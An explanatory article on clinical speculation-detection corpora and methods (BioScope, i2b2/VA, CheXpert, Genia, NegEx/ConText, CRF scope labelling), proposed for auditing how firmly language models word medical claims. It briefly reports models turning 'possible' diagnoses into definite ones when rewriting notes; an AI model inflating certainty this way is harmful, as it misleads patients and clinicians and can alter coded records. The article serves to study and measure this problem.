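# Using clinical speculation-detection resources to audit confidence in generated text

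## What is speculation detection, and what would it audit in generated text?

Speculation detection is the language-processing task of identifying statements that a writer presents as possible or probable rather than as fact. Much of the work comes from medicine and biology, where researchers wanted software to extract reliable facts from doctors' notes and scientific papers. Large language models now write, summarise and simplify the same kinds of text. A tool that detects speculation in a doctor's note might also measure how firmly a model words its claims, though this is a more demanding task.

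### Why "possible pneumonia" needed its own label

Hospitals record much of what they know about patients in prose. A search of those records for "pneumonia" will return patients who have it, patients whose X-rays ruled it out and patients whose doctors only considered it. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, used a program called NegEx to identify the ruled-out cases. They noted that many of the conditions doctors mention most often are ones the patient does not have, and that ordinary search engines ignore words such as "no" that mark the negation.

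To test NegEx, the researchers had three physicians judge 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases. The physicians rated 728 present, 343 absent and 164 ambiguous. The researchers had chosen half the sentences for their negation-like phrases, so ordinary notes will have different proportions. NegEx's task was only to detect whether a condition was absent, so the researchers counted ambiguous mentions as present when scoring it. A negation detector can therefore work perfectly and still group "possible pneumonia" with "pneumonia".

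Recording an uncertain diagnosis as a definite one can cost a hospital money. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, a description of a large hand-labelled collection of biomedical sentences, gave the example of a hospital that does this and pays a penalty for over-coding. The current American rules, in CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), treat the same words in opposite ways for outpatients and inpatients. For an outpatient, the coder must not record a "probable" or "suspected" pneumonia as pneumonia, and codes the symptom or abnormal test result instead. For an inpatient leaving a short-term hospital, the coder records the uncertain diagnosis as if it were established, because the tests and early treatment are much the same either way. A rewrite that drops the word "possible" from a clinic letter can therefore change the patient's coded record.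 The same omission in an inpatient's discharge summary may leave the code unchanged but still mislead the next doctor who reads it.

The wording of a diagnosis can also affect treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

### The working vocabulary

*Speculation* means presenting a statement as possible or probable, not as fact. A radiologist who writes that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, "is possible" in the right mid zone is speculating, because they assert neither that the collapse is present nor that it is absent.

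A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" in "these findings may be from an acute pneumonia". A *booster* strengthens that commitment, such as "clearly" in "this is clearly pneumonia". A plain statement such as "the patient has pneumonia" commits the writer about as fully as English allows, but it contains no booster that a program could find using a word list.

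A *cue* is the exact wording that an annotator or a program marks as signalling speculation or negation. In "mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is the whole phrase "raises the question of", because no single word in it expresses doubt on its own. A speculation cue can also look like negation. A doctor who writes that pneumonia "cannot be excluded" means that it is still possible.

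*Scope* is the stretch of a sentence whose meaning the cue affects. Chapman and colleagues illustrated it with "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", in which "no" applies to the infiltrates (shadows on the lung) but not to the fast heartbeat. Programs make serious errors in judging scope. Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, describe a scan report that listed a "question of" nodules in the lung and then multiple liver metastases. Their program applied the cue to the metastases as well and labelled them as possible, although the doctor had stated them as fact.

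*Assertion status* labels the medical condition rather than the words. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) uses six labels: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional (for instance, only on exertion) and not associated with the patient. In "Patient should return if she develops fever", an example from *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007), the fever is hypothetical. The patient does not have a fever, and the doctor is not suggesting that she might. Neither a possible nor a hypothetical condition is an established fact, but only "possible" means that the doctor is unsure whether the patient has the condition now.

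### Four quantities that people run together

Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and writes, "The patient has pneumonia." Asking how confident that sentence is could mean any of four things.

*Expressed certainty* is how strongly the wording commits to the claim, as a reader would understand it. Here it is almost total. *Evidence strength* is how well the X-ray, blood tests and examination support the claim, regardless of the wording, and it could be low. *Internal confidence* is how sure the model is. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, or by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. If 12 of 20 answers are pneumonia, the estimate is 0.6. *Correctness* is whether the patient has pneumonia.

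Any of these can move without the others. A doctor can guess right on thin evidence. "Possible pneumonia" can be exactly the right thing to write about someone who turns out to have a cold. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, accordingly treat expressed certainty as a separate axis from factuality and from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right. (A well-calibrated forecaster who says "80 per cent" is right about 80 times in 100.)

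*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covered 30 models and found that, on average, a model's reported confidence in an answer was only weakly related to the confidence estimated from its internal probabilities.

ternal confidence read off in this way has limits as a yardstick for prose, since the models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* gave their confidence on request, and unprompted hedging may behave differently.

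Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected models' expressions of confidence in seven languages and argue that people's understanding of such phrases is fuzzy and differs between languages. If so, "may" corresponds to a spread of numbers across readers, and any single score for expressed certainty is a summary of that spread.

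### The audit as a comparison

An audit of confidence compares expressed certainty with one of the other three quantities. If that quantity is evidence strength, a sentence that sounds more certain than the test results justify is an overclaim, even if the patient does turn out to have pneumonia. If it is correctness, the audit measures calibration, which requires many claims with known outcomes.

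Comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence is called faithful calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a score for it that equals 0.5 when the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence and 1 when the two match perfectly. A model that is sure of a falsehood and states it flatly would score well. The score isn't meant to measure accuracy, so a hospital deciding whether to believe the model would need a different measure.

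Speculation detectors analyze only the wording, so they can supply at most the first term of any of these comparisons. The second term has to come from a patient's test results, repeated samples from the model, or a later diagnosis.

Rewriting is the easiest case, because there the source text can supply the second term. Belem and colleagues write the audit as a subtraction. Let *c*(*x*) be the expressed certainty of a text *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change made by a rewrite is then

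δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

If readers would put the source at 0.5 and the rewrite at 0.9, δ is +0.4. A positive value means the rewrite states a claim more strongly than its source did, which is called *certainty inflation*, and a negative value indicates *certainty deflation*. Du and colleagues found that models given no special instruction kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time.

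The subtraction uses the doctor's wording as a proxy for the evidence because, according to Du and colleagues, a phrase like "possible pneumonia" indicates to the reader how strong the available evidence is. But the proxy is only as reliable as the doctor's judgement, so if the doctor overclaimed in the original note, a rewrite that copies the overclaim exactly gets a δ of zero.

An invented example shows the kind of text an audit has to handle. An opacity is a pale patch on an X-ray.

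> Source: "Opacity at the left base may represent atelectasis; pneumonia cannot be excluded."
>
> Rewrite: "You have a partly collapsed area in your left lung, and the doctors have not ruled out pneumonia."

The first claim became firmer and the second did not.

### Scoring programs and annotators

Researchers score a detector by comparing its labels with those of human experts. *Precision* is the share of the detector's labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it finds. In a test on 90 emergency-department reports, ConText, a successor to NegEx, labelled 35 mentions as hypothetical. The physician whose labels served as the standard agreed with 33 and had marked 7 more that ConText missed. Precision was 33/35, or 94 per cent, and recall was 33/40, or about 83 per cent.

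*F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 88 per cent here. It stays close to the lower figure. A program with perfect precision and 10 per cent recall has an F1 of 18 per cent, whereas the plain average is 55 per cent.

An overall score can hide poor performance on a rare label such as "possible". That label made up under 5 per cent of the 18,550 mentions in the test set that Kim and colleagues used, so a program that never used it could still be right about 95 per cent of the time. Their first system had an F1 of 93.0 per cent over all six labels, but on "possible" its precision was 80.0 per cent, its recall 45.3 per cent and its F1 57.9 per cent. It therefore missed more than half of the statements that an audit of hedging would most need to find.

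The human labels also need checking. Raw agreement between annotators overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people labeling at random will sometimes agree. *Kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. Given how often each person used each category, they would be expected to agree on 54 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

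Correcting for chance agreement is essential when a label is rare. If two annotators each assign one category to 95 per cent of items, they would agree on 90.5 per cent of items by chance, so a pair who agree on 90 per cent have done slightly worse than chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure calculated from disagreement. It can be used with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and it can count small differences on a scale as less serious than large ones. Belem and colleagues obtained an alpha of about 0.25 when they asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, and by how much. That is low compared with the 0.67 that Artstein and Poesio mention as an accepted threshold, though researchers dispute where the threshold should be. The average of many readers' judgments can still be steadier than any one of them, but a low alpha makes a single annotator's judgment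 a poor standard for evaluating a program.

High agreement among readers would not show that a statement is true either. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. If ten readers all interpret "the patient has pneumonia" as certain, their agreement is good evidence that the wording expresses certainty, but not that the patient has pneumonia.

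## What do the annotated corpora record?

Researchers train and score speculation detectors on annotated corpora, which are collections of text in which people have marked uncertain statements according to written rules. Depending on the corpus, the label applies to a few words, a medical condition, a biological event or a whole sentence. The same statement can therefore count as speculative in one corpus and as fact in another, and anyone who uses an existing detector for an audit also adopts its corpus's choice of what to label.

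### BioScope: the shortest cue and the widest scope

Only one of BioScope's three parts is clinical. Vincze and colleagues took 6,383 sentences from 1,954 radiology reports, 2,670 from nine full scientific papers and 11,871 from 1,273 abstracts of biology papers. The radiology reports came from a 2007 contest in assigning diagnosis codes and average just over three sentences each. The corpus contains no discharge summaries or clinic letters. Speculation appears in 13.4 per cent of the clinical sentences, 17.7 per cent of the abstract sentences and 19.4 per cent of the full-paper sentences.

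The annotators marked the smallest unit that expresses doubt as the cue. In "The picture most likely reflects airways disease", the cue is "likely" alone, because "likely" is speculative with or without "most". When two words each express doubt independently, as in "may indicate early reactive airways disease", the annotators marked two cues, one inside the scope of the other.

This rule suits a program that only has to find hedges. It is less helpful for measuring their strength, since "likely" and "most likely" get the same mark. In "A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded" (adenopathy is enlargement of the lymph nodes), the cue leaves out "completely", although that word makes the possibility sound more remote.

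The annotators extended each scope to the largest grammatical unit possible. The scope of a verb such as "may" or "suggest" usually runs from the verb to the end of its clause. If the verb is passive, the scope also includes the subject, because the subject is what the verb acts on.

Some sentences have more than one possible scope. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected" might describe a disease that is certainly mild and either viral or reactive, or a choice between a mild viral disease and a reactive one of unstated severity. Context rarely settles such cases, so Vincze and colleagues chose the wider scope, which includes "mild", and BioScope scopes can therefore include words that are not in doubt.

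BioScope does not mark plain statements. It does not mark questions either, according to the University of Szeged's *Annotation guidelines*, even though people ask them because they are uncertain. It also has no label for boosters, so it annotates "this is clearly pneumonia" and "this is pneumonia" identically. An auditor could use the corpus to study how hedges disappear from a text, but it has no labeled examples for learning to spot certainty that a writer has added.

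The same word can be a speculation cue in one kind of text and not in another. Vincze and colleagues found that "or" signalled speculation in 98 per cent of its occurrences in the radiology reports and 9 per cent in the abstracts. Radiologists mostly use the word to give alternative diagnoses, whereas biologists mostly use it to join items in a list. A language model's letter to a patient belongs to neither genre, so BioScope can't be used to determine how often "or" would be a hedge there.

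Two linguistics students annotated each part independently. A chief linguist wrote the guidelines, revised them as problems came up and settled the disagreements. The table gives the students' agreement on speculation as F1 scores, with one student's labels treated as the standard for the other's. Vincze and colleagues explain on the corpus's homepage that they compared scopes only where both students had marked the same cue. Multiplying the first two columns therefore gives the agreement on cue and scope together.

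| Part of BioScope | Same cue | Same scope, given the same cue | Same cue and same scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 84.0% | 81.9% | 68.8% |
| Abstracts | 79.1% | 76.7% | 60.7% |
| Full papers | 77.6% | 62.5% | 48.5% |

In full papers, the students agreed on only about half of the hedges. They agreed more often on negation cues (90.7 per cent in the radiology reports and 91.5 per cent in the abstracts), so hedges are harder than negation for people as well as for programs.

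The published labels also match one student's annotations more closely than the other's, with 89.7 per cent agreement versus 66.7 per cent on speculation scopes in full papers. Vincze and colleagues attribute the gap to experience in analysing scientific texts.

The chief linguist reviewed only the disagreements, so mistakes that both students made could have gone unnoticed. To check for these, the team took 200 examples from each type of text, all ones on which the students had agreed exactly, and compared them with the chief linguist's own annotation. The speculation cues matched in 99.6 per cent of cases and the full scopes in 98.9 per cent. Shared mistakes therefore appear to have been rare, as judged by the chief linguist, who had trained both students.

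### The same scheme in French

BioScope's method can be used for other languages, though not every hedge is a separate word. In *Speculation and Negation Detection in French Biomedical Corpora*, Dalloux, Claveau and Grabar (2019) marked cues and scopes in two collections. The first has 6,547 sentences from clinical trial protocols, 630 of them speculative, and the second has 3,811 sentences from published descriptions of individual patients, 226 of them speculative. The researchers judged the second collection too small to train a speculation detector on its own.

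French writers can hedge with a verb ending. "Elle aurait eu la pose" of a contraceptive device means the patient reportedly had one fitted. The only sign of doubt is the conditional "aurait" in place of "a". A list of hedging words would miss this unless it included the conditional forms of every verb. Dalloux and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 between annotators for negation but none for speculation, so the reliability of the speculation labels is unknown.

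### Labels on conditions: the i2b2/VA challenge

Hospital researchers usually want to know about the disease, whatever words the doctor used. The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a contest run by an American research centre with the Department of Veterans Affairs, was designed to meet that need. Its annotators marked each medical problem in a set of hospital notes and gave it one of the six assertion labels that Kim and colleagues used, but did not mark the words that justified the label.

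A condition can therefore be labelled "possible" without any hedge nearby. In one example from *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records*, a doctor lists pending blood tests for Bartonella, Francisella, Yersinia and EBV, and all four infections have the label "possible". The doctor has not written "may" or "suspected", but a reader infers the uncertainty because the results have not come back. A cue list would catch it only if it included "pending".

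Labels on conditions are less suited to recording doubts about causes. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the label "possible" with "Small stroke, nearly recovered, likely embolic from carotid artery". The doctor is sure of the stroke but unsure whether a clot from the neck caused it. The scheme can record both the certainty and the doubt only if the annotators treat the cause as a separate problem.

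"Possible" is also rare in the test set that researchers can still obtain, as the breakdown from Kocaman and colleagues shows:

| Assertion label | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 68.5% |
| Absent | 2,594 | 20.6% |
| Possible | 652 | 5.2% |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 3.5% |
| Conditional | 148 | 1.2% |
| Associated with someone else | 131 | 1.0% |
| Total | 12,592 | 100% |

A random sample of 200 problems from this set would contain about ten marked as possible, too few to estimate how many a detector misses. An auditor who wants a usable figure has to seek out hedged statements, but the sample then no longer shows how common they are. The 5.2 per cent is not comparable with BioScope's 13.4 per cent for radiology, because the first is a share of problems and the second is a share of sentences.

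The set was larger when Kim and colleagues used it, with 18,550 problems. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that the version now available lacks the notes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. That leaves 170 of the original 349 training notes and 256 of the 477 test notes. Papers from 2011 and recent papers therefore report scores on different test sets, even when both call theirs "i2b2 2010".

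Some of the six labels can be hard to tell apart. Kocaman and colleagues dropped "conditional" when they trained a language model on the data, because they found it too easily confused with "hypothetical". Commercial services use different sets of labels. Microsoft's service has three versions of "possible" (positive, negative and neutral), which Kocaman and colleagues had to merge into one for comparison with the i2b2 labels. The merged label doesn't show whether a doctor leaned towards the diagnosis or away from it.

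### "Uncertain" in chest X-ray datasets

CheXpert, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2019, also labels conditions, but a program assigned the labels. The dataset covers 224,316 chest X-rays. The program applied hand-written rules to the radiologists' reports and marked each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or a fracture, as positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank if the report did not mention it.

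Each observation gets one value for the whole report. The value is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if no mention is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative only if every mention is negative. A report with "possible pneumonia" in one sentence and "left lower lobe pneumonia" in another is therefore labeled positive. That is reasonable for training programs to read X-rays, which is the dataset's purpose, but it discards the hedged mention, which an auditor would need to see how much confidence each sentence expresses.

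The "uncertain" label is also used both when the radiologist is unsure of the diagnosis and when the wording leaves it unclear, as in "heart size is stable", an example from Irvin and colleagues. The radiologist may know whether the heart is enlarged but has written only that its size has not changed. Counting every "uncertain" label as a hedge would therefore overstate how tentative radiologists are.

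### Labels on events, and how far two corpora disagree

The Genia Event corpus comes from molecular biology, where researchers want to extract events such as "protein A activates gene B". Nawaz, Thompson and Ananiadou (2013), in *Negated bio-events*, count 36,858 events in its 1,000 abstracts. Each event consists of a trigger word and its participants. In "The results suggest that the narL gene product activates the nitrate reductase operon", the trigger is "activates", and the participants are the gene product and the operon, a group of genes that a cell switches on together.

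Genia's annotators gave each event one of three certainty labels. "Certain" is the default, "probable" is for events whose existence the authors do not state outright, and "doubtful" is for events the authors are still investigating or propose as part of a hypothesis. As in the i2b2 data, the annotators did not mark the words that led them to each label.

BioScope's abstracts come from the Genia collection, so the two corpora overlap. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compares their two sets of expert labels on the same 8,942 sentences. It counts a match for speculation when at least one word of an event labeled probable in Genia falls inside a BioScope speculation scope.

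The reported overall agreement rate of 48 per cent pools speculation with negation and corresponds to an F1 score. The same formula gives about 60 per cent for negation alone and 40 per cent for speculation alone. The speculation labels matched on 1,295 events and differed on 3,941.

Almost all the disagreement is over events that BioScope's scopes include but that the biologists who annotated Genia did not consider uncertain. Of the 1,475 events that Genia's annotators called probable, 88 per cent fell inside a BioScope scope. But BioScope's scopes touched 5,056 events in all, and Genia's annotators called only 26 per cent of those probable.

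To find out why, Vincze and colleagues examined 200 sentences with mismatches, half of them concerning negation. Events nested inside other events caused 68 per cent of the mismatches in which only BioScope had marked an event. In one abstract, the authors write that their data "suggest" that changes in a protein complex are a key mechanism for increasing the activity of the IL-2 gene, and that these changes "may underlie" a related process. Genia annotates six events in this sentence and labels two of them probable, namely being a key mechanism and underlying the process. BioScope's scope for "suggest" runs to the end of the sentence and covers all six, although the authors are tentative only about why IL-2 activity increases.

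The same thing would happen with a medical sentence such as "The rash may explain the patient's fever". The fever is a fact, and only the link to the rash is in doubt. An auditor who treated everything inside the scope as hedged would conclude that the doctor was unsure about the fever, and might then mark a faithful summary as exaggerated for stating the fever plainly. A scope is a good starting point for scoring individual claims, but someone still has to work out which claim the hedge applies to.

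Where only Genia had marked an event, 72 per cent of the mismatches came from different views of what words mean. Genia's annotators, unlike BioScope's, treated statements about ability as probable, including adjectives such as "inducible", because a gene that can be switched on is not necessarily on. The two teams also disagreed about phrases such as "are traditionally considered to be responsible", which Genia counts as probable. In BioScope's terms, the phrase omits who holds the view but does not express doubt about it. Annotation errors explained 11 per cent of the Genia-only mismatches and 5 per cent of those where only BioScope had marked the event.

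These figures exclude Genia's "doubtful" events, which Vincze and colleagues left out because only 17 per cent of them had words inside a BioScope speculation scope. A sentence in which researchers "investigated if" a virus had some effect is doubtful in Genia, but BioScope marks such a sentence only when it contains a recognised cue. Including these events would lower the measured agreement between the two corpora even further.

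### Labels on whole sentences

A coarser approach records only whether a sentence contains any uncertainty. This was the first exercise in the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a contest that the BioScope team helped to organise. The second was to find cues and their scopes. Teams trained their systems on BioScope's abstracts and papers, and the organisers annotated 15 more biomedical articles for the test. A sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one cue, so a long sentence with four firm claims and one tentative one had the same label as a sentence that was tentative throughout.

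The contest also included Wikipedia sentences, which the organisers had annotated for "weasel" phrases, such as "it is widely believed", that attribute an opinion to nobody in particular. Vincze and colleagues point out that such a phrase leaves the source of the claim uncertain and gives little indication of whether the claim is true. A program trained on these sentences would therefore flag vague attribution, which auditors of medical text might want to count separately from clinical doubt.

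Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, argue that the older corpora define uncertainty too narrowly for scientific writing. They count a sentence as uncertain if it explicitly expresses missing or insufficient knowledge, or a lack of precision. Their corpus has 975 sentences from 312 articles in medicine, biology, the social sciences and interdisciplinary journals. Two annotators labelled each sentence as uncertain or not. In the uncertain sentences, they marked the words that expressed the uncertainty and recorded whether it belonged to the article's own authors, to earlier studies or to both.

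The researchers sorted the marked phrases into twelve groups. Some are familiar, such as modal verbs and conjecture. Others go well beyond BioScope and cover predictions, disagreement with earlier findings, and warnings that a result may not apply to other populations. "The study needs to be replicated in different settings" counts as uncertain, although it contains no word that a traditional hedge list would include. "To our knowledge, this is the first study" also counts, although most readers would take it as a qualified claim of novelty.

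Of the 975 sentences, 434 (45 per cent) are uncertain. That share doesn't show how often scientists hedge, because the team found 880 of the sentences by searching for words on existing cue lists and only 95 by reading articles through. The scheme was meant to cover a broader range of uncertainty, but this method limits that range because kinds of uncertainty without a listed word could enter the corpus only through those 95 sentences or by accident. The medical share is small, since 621 of the sentences come from social science.

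The label that identifies who is uncertain has no counterpart in BioScope or the i2b2 data. It could be useful for auditing rewrites, which often turn a radiologist's own doubt ("pneumonia cannot be excluded") into a report of someone else's ("the doctors have not ruled out pneumonia").

### One sentence under four schemes

The invented radiology sentence from the previous section, "Opacity at the left base may represent atelectasis; pneumonia cannot be excluded," shows how much the labels depend on the scheme. None of the corpora contains it, so the labels below come from applying each scheme's published rules.

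| Scheme | What carries the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BioScope | Words and stretches of the sentence | Cue "may", with scope "may represent atelectasis". Cue "cannot be excluded", with scope "pneumonia cannot be excluded". |
| i2b2/VA 2010 | Each medical problem | Opacity: present. Atelectasis: possible. Pneumonia: possible. |
| CheXpert | Each of 14 observations, over the whole report | Lung opacity: positive. Atelectasis: uncertain. Pneumonia: uncertain. The rest: blank. |
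| Ningrum and colleagues | The sentence | Uncertain: yes, because of "may" and "cannot be excluded". The uncertainty is the author's own. |

BioScope, i2b2 and CheXpert treat the opacity as a fact and the two diagnoses as uncertain. The sentence-level label gives a single "yes" for all three claims. Genia's annotators would probably have left the sentence unannotated, since it describes no molecular event.

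The difference matters when a model rewrites the sentence as "You have a partly collapsed area in your left lung, and the doctors have not ruled out pneumonia." Under the i2b2 scheme, the label for atelectasis changes from possible to present, which is the inflation an audit is meant to detect. Under a scheme that labels whole sentences, the rewrite is still uncertain because of the pneumonia, so its label does not change.

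None of the four annotation schemes distinguishes "may represent" from "cannot be excluded", although many readers would take the second as the weaker suggestion. Measuring that difference requires a graded scale, which they do not have.

### Who may use the corpora

Access depends mainly on whether the text came from patients. The Genia Event corpus is open access, according to Nawaz and colleagues, and Ningrum and colleagues have put their sentences in a public archive. BioScope is free for research, and businesses can buy it for what Vincze and colleagues call a modest price. Because of licensing, users of its radiology part have to download the original reports from Cincinnati Children's Hospital and merge them with the annotations using software from the BioScope homepage. The 15 test articles from CoNLL-2010 require registration.

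The i2b2 notes come with stricter conditions, even though names and other identifying details have been removed. According to the *Data Sets* page of n2c2, the programme that now distributes the notes, every user must apply individually and sign an agreement, and nobody may pass copies to a colleague or post them online. n2c2's *Data Use Agreement* has separate academic and corporate versions. Because of ethics-board limits, only part of the 2010 data remains available.

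The main obstacle for anyone auditing language models is that many models run on another company's computers, so a researcher who wants one to rewrite a note must send the note to that company. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) addresses this for MIMIC, a widely used family of hospital datasets that includes chest X-ray reports. The user agreement forbids sharing the records with third parties, including through a programming interface, and outside language-model services may not retain them. PhysioNet strongly recommends that researchers run the model on their own machines.

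Kocaman and colleagues faced the same restriction when they wanted to test OpenAI's GPT-4o on the i2b2 notes. To comply, they disguised the personal details and medical terms before sending the text. GPT-4o's score is therefore harder to compare with those of programs that read the original notes.

Disguising the medical terms would be a bigger problem in an audit of rewriting. If a substituted diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms around it, a model might reasonably hedge more than it would with the real note. An auditor who wants genuine clinical text is therefore mostly limited to models that run locally. To test a hosted model, the auditor would have to use published material, such as BioScope's abstracts and papers or the French case descriptions, or write new notes.

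## How do detectors find speculation, and how accurate are they on clinicians' writing?

The oldest detectors match text against hand-written lists of phrases. Later ones learn from annotated corpora, and the newest are language models that researchers fine-tune or prompt. In a 2025 comparison on the i2b2 hospital notes, the best systems scored about 0.96 overall, but none scored above 0.79 on "possible", the label that matters most for an audit of hedging.

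### Trigger lists

NegEx and its successor ConText start with conditions that another program has already located in the sentence. According to *ContextD*, which describes a Dutch version of ConText, each condition is first assigned the default values of not negated, recent, and belonging to the patient. The program then searches for trigger phrases and changes a value if the condition falls within a trigger's scope.

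The search uses four lists of phrases. Pre-triggers, such as "no signs of", come before the condition, and their scope runs to the end of the sentence. Post-triggers, such as "ruled out", come after it, and their scope runs back to the beginning of the sentence. Termination triggers, such as "but", cut a scope short. Pseudo-triggers look like triggers but should not count. For example, "no change in the effusion" does not mean the effusion is absent.

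This version of ConText does not cover uncertainty. Researchers later extended it to cover certainty and used it on radiology findings of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, according to *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports*. medSpaCy, a free Python library for clinical text, includes a version of ConText with a category for possible conditions, and users can add their own phrases.

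An invented sentence shows how the method works and where it fails. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

> "Findings suspicious for pneumonia, but the pleural effusion is unchanged and a rib fracture cannot be excluded."

Suppose the lists contain "suspicious for" as a pre-trigger for "possible", "cannot be excluded" as a post-trigger for "possible", and "but" as a stopping word.

| Condition | Matching trigger | Direction of scope | Stopping word | Label |
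|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | "suspicious for" | Rightwards | "but" | Possible |
| Pleural effusion | "cannot be excluded" | Leftwards | "but" | Possible (wrong) |
| Rib fracture | "cannot be excluded" | Leftwards | "but" | Possible |

"But" stops the first trigger's scope before it reaches the effusion, but the second trigger's scope runs back past "and" and includes it. Making "and" a stopping word would correct this sentence but break "pneumonia and effusion cannot be excluded", because the scope would no longer reach the pneumonia. The program must also prefer the longest match, or it might match "excluded" alone, treat it as a negation, and label the fracture absent.

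*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, includes a check of a program of this type. The program has 122 trigger patterns, 32 of them for uncertainty, including "possible", "likely" and "consistent with". Stinard, a physician who also built the program, labelled 189 mentions of conditions in a blinded review. The program gave the same label to 169 of them, or 89.4 per cent.

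The program found all 15 mentions that Stinard considered possible, but it also labeled 15 others "possible", giving a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 for that label. In 11 of its 20 errors, a condition appeared near a hedge such as "likely" or "concerning for", but Stinard read it as present.

Some of these errors may stem from the purpose of the labels. A physician may treat a patient with "likely pneumonia" as having pneumonia, but an audit of expressed certainty should still count the wording as hedged. The i2b2 annotators labelled the "likely embolic" stroke as possible, so a program that treats "likely" as a sign of speculation would agree with them more often than with Stinard.

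Other errors are mistakes under any interpretation. The program labelled the swelling in "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as uncertain, although the doctor was unsure only of its cause. Stinard used the program's labels to generate the benchmark's reference answers, so such mistakes carried over into them. In a sample that Stinard later audited, 60 per cent of the answers about uncertainty were not fully correct.

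The perfect recall is also uncertain, because Stinard sampled mentions according to the program's labels, and only 50 came from the roughly 11,000 it had labelled present. If 1 per cent of those 11,000 were really hedged, the program would have missed about 110 hedges, but a sample of 50 would more often than not contain none of them.

High recall with low precision also appears in research on scientific papers. In *Using uncertainty to link and rank evidence from biomedical literature*, rules alone had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.42 on one collection. On another they were more selective, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.52. The researchers got much better results by giving the rule matches to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, as one kind of evidence among others:

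| Method | F1, first collection | F1, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Trained classifier alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Classifier with rule matches as evidence | 0.76 | 0.88 |

A trigger phrase is therefore useful evidence of speculation even when it is too crude to settle the label.

### Labelling words in sequence

Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, report that Light and colleagues identified speculative sentences slightly more accurately by searching for fixed strings than by training a classifier. Medlock and Briscoe then used the string search as a baseline on a new dataset, where it scored 0.60 at the setting where precision and recall are equal, and their trained classifier scored 0.76. The classifier still failed on statements that something is unknown, which writers tend to express through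 sentence structure rather than a particular word.

These classifiers labelled whole sentences. BioScope made it possible to train programs that also find which words a hedge affects. Morante and Daelemans (2009), in *Learning the scope of hedge cues in biomedical texts*, built one that works in two stages.

In the first stage, a classifier labels each word as beginning a cue, inside a cue or outside any cue. In "Opacity at the left base may represent atelectasis", "may" begins a cue and every other word is outside. The "inside" label marks the later words of longer cues, such as "that" in "indicate that". The classifier chooses each label using features including the word itself, its dictionary form, its part of speech and the three words on each side.

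In the second stage, the program pairs each cue with every word in the sentence and decides whether that word is the first in the cue's scope, the last or neither. The scope of "may", for example, should start at "may" and end at "atelectasis". Three classifiers make this decision independently. One compares the word with the most similar training examples, another uses the boundary that best separates the classes, and the third is a conditional random field. A fourth classifier, also a conditional random field, makes the final decision from their predictions.

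A conditional random field assigns a probability to a whole sequence of labels instead of judging each word separately. For a sentence *x* and a sequence of labels *y*, the usual form is

P(*y* | *x*) = exp[ Σₜ Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ, *x*, *t*) ] ÷ Z(*x*).

Each *f*ₖ is a test applied at word position *t*. For example, a test might equal 1 if the word is "may" and its label is "first", and 0 otherwise. The program learns the weight *w*ₖ from the annotated sentences, and this weight sets how much the test counts for or against a sequence. Z(*x*) is the total over all possible sequences, so the probabilities add up to 1. Because each test can use the previous label as well as the current one, the choice for one word affects the choice for the next.

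The formula links only neighbouring labels, so the output can still contain two last words or no first word for a scope. Morante and Daelemans added fixed rules to repair these cases. For example, if the program finds a last word but no first word, the scope starts at the cue.

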